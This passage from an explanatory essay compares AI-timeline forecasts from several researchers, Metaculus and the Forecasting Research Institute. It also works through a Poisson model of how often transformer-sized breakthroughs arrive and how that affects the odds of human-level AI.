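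One reply doubted that breakthroughs are so sudden. Reasoning models were arguably the largest recent advance, and OpenAI had a prototype long before it released o1. The commenter saw about a 10 per cent chance that a breakthrough would turn much weaker AI into very powerful AI within a month, and another 40 per cent or so that powerful AI would emerge within a year of a new method that had sped up progress. The commenter also thought that improvements since 2017 amounted to much more than two advances the size of the transformer. By that measure, the field has already passed Yudkowsky's upper number through many small steps, although the transformer accounts for a far larger share of the progress in the MIT experiments.

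John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, wrote in late 2022 that deep learning was about one transformer-sized change away from human-level AI. He expected that a system as far ahead of 2022's models as those were ahead of pre-transformer models would be at least human-level. The transformer had come about five years after deep learning took off, so by that pattern the next change was already due. But he thought it would be harder, and his median estimate was longer than five years.

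Two years later, Wentworth made his estimate depend on whether people were too excited about reasoning models. If they were, which he thought more likely than not, one big change was still missing and about ten years seemed reasonable. He predicted that in that case an "AI winter" of falling interest and funding would probably follow within a year or so. If they were not, he expected AI to become able to improve itself in two or three years. No winter came, but this is only weak evidence against the ten-year case, because investors can remain enthusiastic about useful products that never lead to human-level AI.

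People who think language models will stop improving disagree about what that implies. According to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, they can be confident only about the next year or two, because AI changes completely over ten or twenty years. A LessWrong commenter saw no good reason to expect a much better approach within five or ten years, arguing that neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding its main algorithm.

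In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander makes an estimate without deciding what is missing. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something is likely to last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If the present is a random moment in a gap between breakthroughs, and the gap has already lasted a years, the chance that it ends within t more years is

t ÷ (t + a).

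The transformer is nine years old. That gives a 25 per cent chance of an equally important invention within three years, 50 per cent within nine, and 53 per cent within ten. For an invention as important as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 per cent after about five years. He thinks the real waits will be shorter, because the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast and he expects research to speed up further once AI systems can contribute to it. He also expects companies to scale up a new method quickly, since they already have the chips.

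### A Poisson model

A Poisson process is the simplest model of events that happen at random but at a steady average rate. If that rate produces an average of m breakthroughs in some period, the chance of exactly k is

e^(−m) × mᵏ ÷ k!

where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. Suppose transformer-sized breakthroughs come once every eight years on average. This roughly matches Alexander's dates, which include two such events, deep learning and the transformer, in the sixteen years since 2010. Over ten years, m is 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25, so

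P(at least one) = 1 − e^(−1.25) ≈ 71 per cent

P(at least two) = 1 − e^(−1.25) × (1 + 1.25) ≈ 36 per cent.

If more funding doubles the rate, m becomes 2.5.

| Breakthroughs needed | One every eight years | One every four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 92% |
| 2 | 36% | 71% |
| 3 | 13% | 46% |

The number of breakthroughs needed matters as much as the speed of the search, since needing one breakthrough instead of two raises the probability of success about as much as doubling the rate does. Someone who thinks zero, one and two are equally likely, and that zero would mean success within ten years, should put the probability of success by then at 69 per cent at the slower rate and 88 per cent at the faster one. If researchers duplicate one another's work, doubling the rate would take more than double the money. For example, if output grows as the ¾ power of effort, it would take about 2.5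 times the effort.

Two events in sixteen years are too few to estimate the rate well. It could easily be one every five years or one every twenty. Suppose we first give equal probability to every range over which the rate doubles, then weight each possible rate by how well it explains the two events. The chance of at least one more event within ten years then falls from 71 per cent to 62, and the chance of at least two falls from 36 per cent to 33.

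A breakthrough also takes time to have its full effect. GPT-3 came three years after the transformer. If the last breakthrough has to happen within seven years to leave three for development, the original chances fall to 58 and 22 per cent. Alexander would assume a shorter delay than three years, and Benson-Tilsen would presumably assume a longer one.

The definition of a breakthrough affects both the rate of breakthroughs and the number required for human-level AI. Demski's two pivots in four years give a rate of one every two years, far faster than one advance as large as the transformer every eight years. But those pivots were smaller, so human-level AI might take more of them. If it needs five, the chance within ten years is 56 per cent. Combining the rate of small advances with the number of large ones required gives a date that is much too early.

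Benson-Tilsen suggested a similar model for his own forecast. He would combine several Erlang distributions, which describe the time until a given number of random events have occurred, and adjust them for the number of people doing original research. At an average of one breakthrough every eight years, four breakthroughs have a 7 per cent chance of arriving within twelve and a half years, which fits the 3–10 per cent he gave. But the median date for the fourth breakthrough, counting from 2023, would be about 2052, and his median was 2075. To match both of his figures, he has to allow that far more than four breakthroughs may still be needed.

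### Forecasts in 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, relies mainly on trends in ability. Its model extends METR's time horizons to an "automated coder", an AI system that can do all the programming at a leading AI company, and then estimates how much faster research would go. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the doubling time of the horizon at 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 would reach 2,000 hours, or one working year, between July and October 2028. A system that does all of a company's programming is still short of human-level AI, and a trend in software tasks may not continue into work that is hard to check. A forecast like this accounts for new ideas only by assuming that they will keep arriving fast enough to sustain the trend.

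Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gives more weight to the limits on compute. He expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 thread on the Effective Altruism Forum about his essays on AI and compute. That is slightly earlier than Todd and Nesov expect a slowdown, and it is a forecast of the speed of progress rather than a date for human-level AI.

Byrnes, whose division of the mind Harth borrowed, expects AGI to come from an approach that nobody has discovered yet. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he gives it "probably 5–25 years", adding that nobody really knows. His standard for AGI is high, and existing AI falls short of it partly because no system can write a business plan, found a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. Although his forecast depends almost entirely on new ideas, its range begins only five years away.

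Two other forecasts combine the judgement of many people, who may have weighed compute, trends and new ideas differently. In July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028, and about 1,900 expected the "first general AI system" in October 2032. To count as weakly general AI, one system must pass a fixed list of tests, including a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The 2032 forecast is for a system that passes harder tests, and it also requires a robot that can assemble a model car.

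The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The experts' two figures together imply a chance of about 40 per cent by 2050. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

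The institute's panel had to imagine AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. That standard is much closer to human-level AI than Metaculus's lists of tests, which probably explains part of the 18-year difference between October 2032 and 2050. A system could pass every test on a list years before it could do all the work of a good lawyer or manager.
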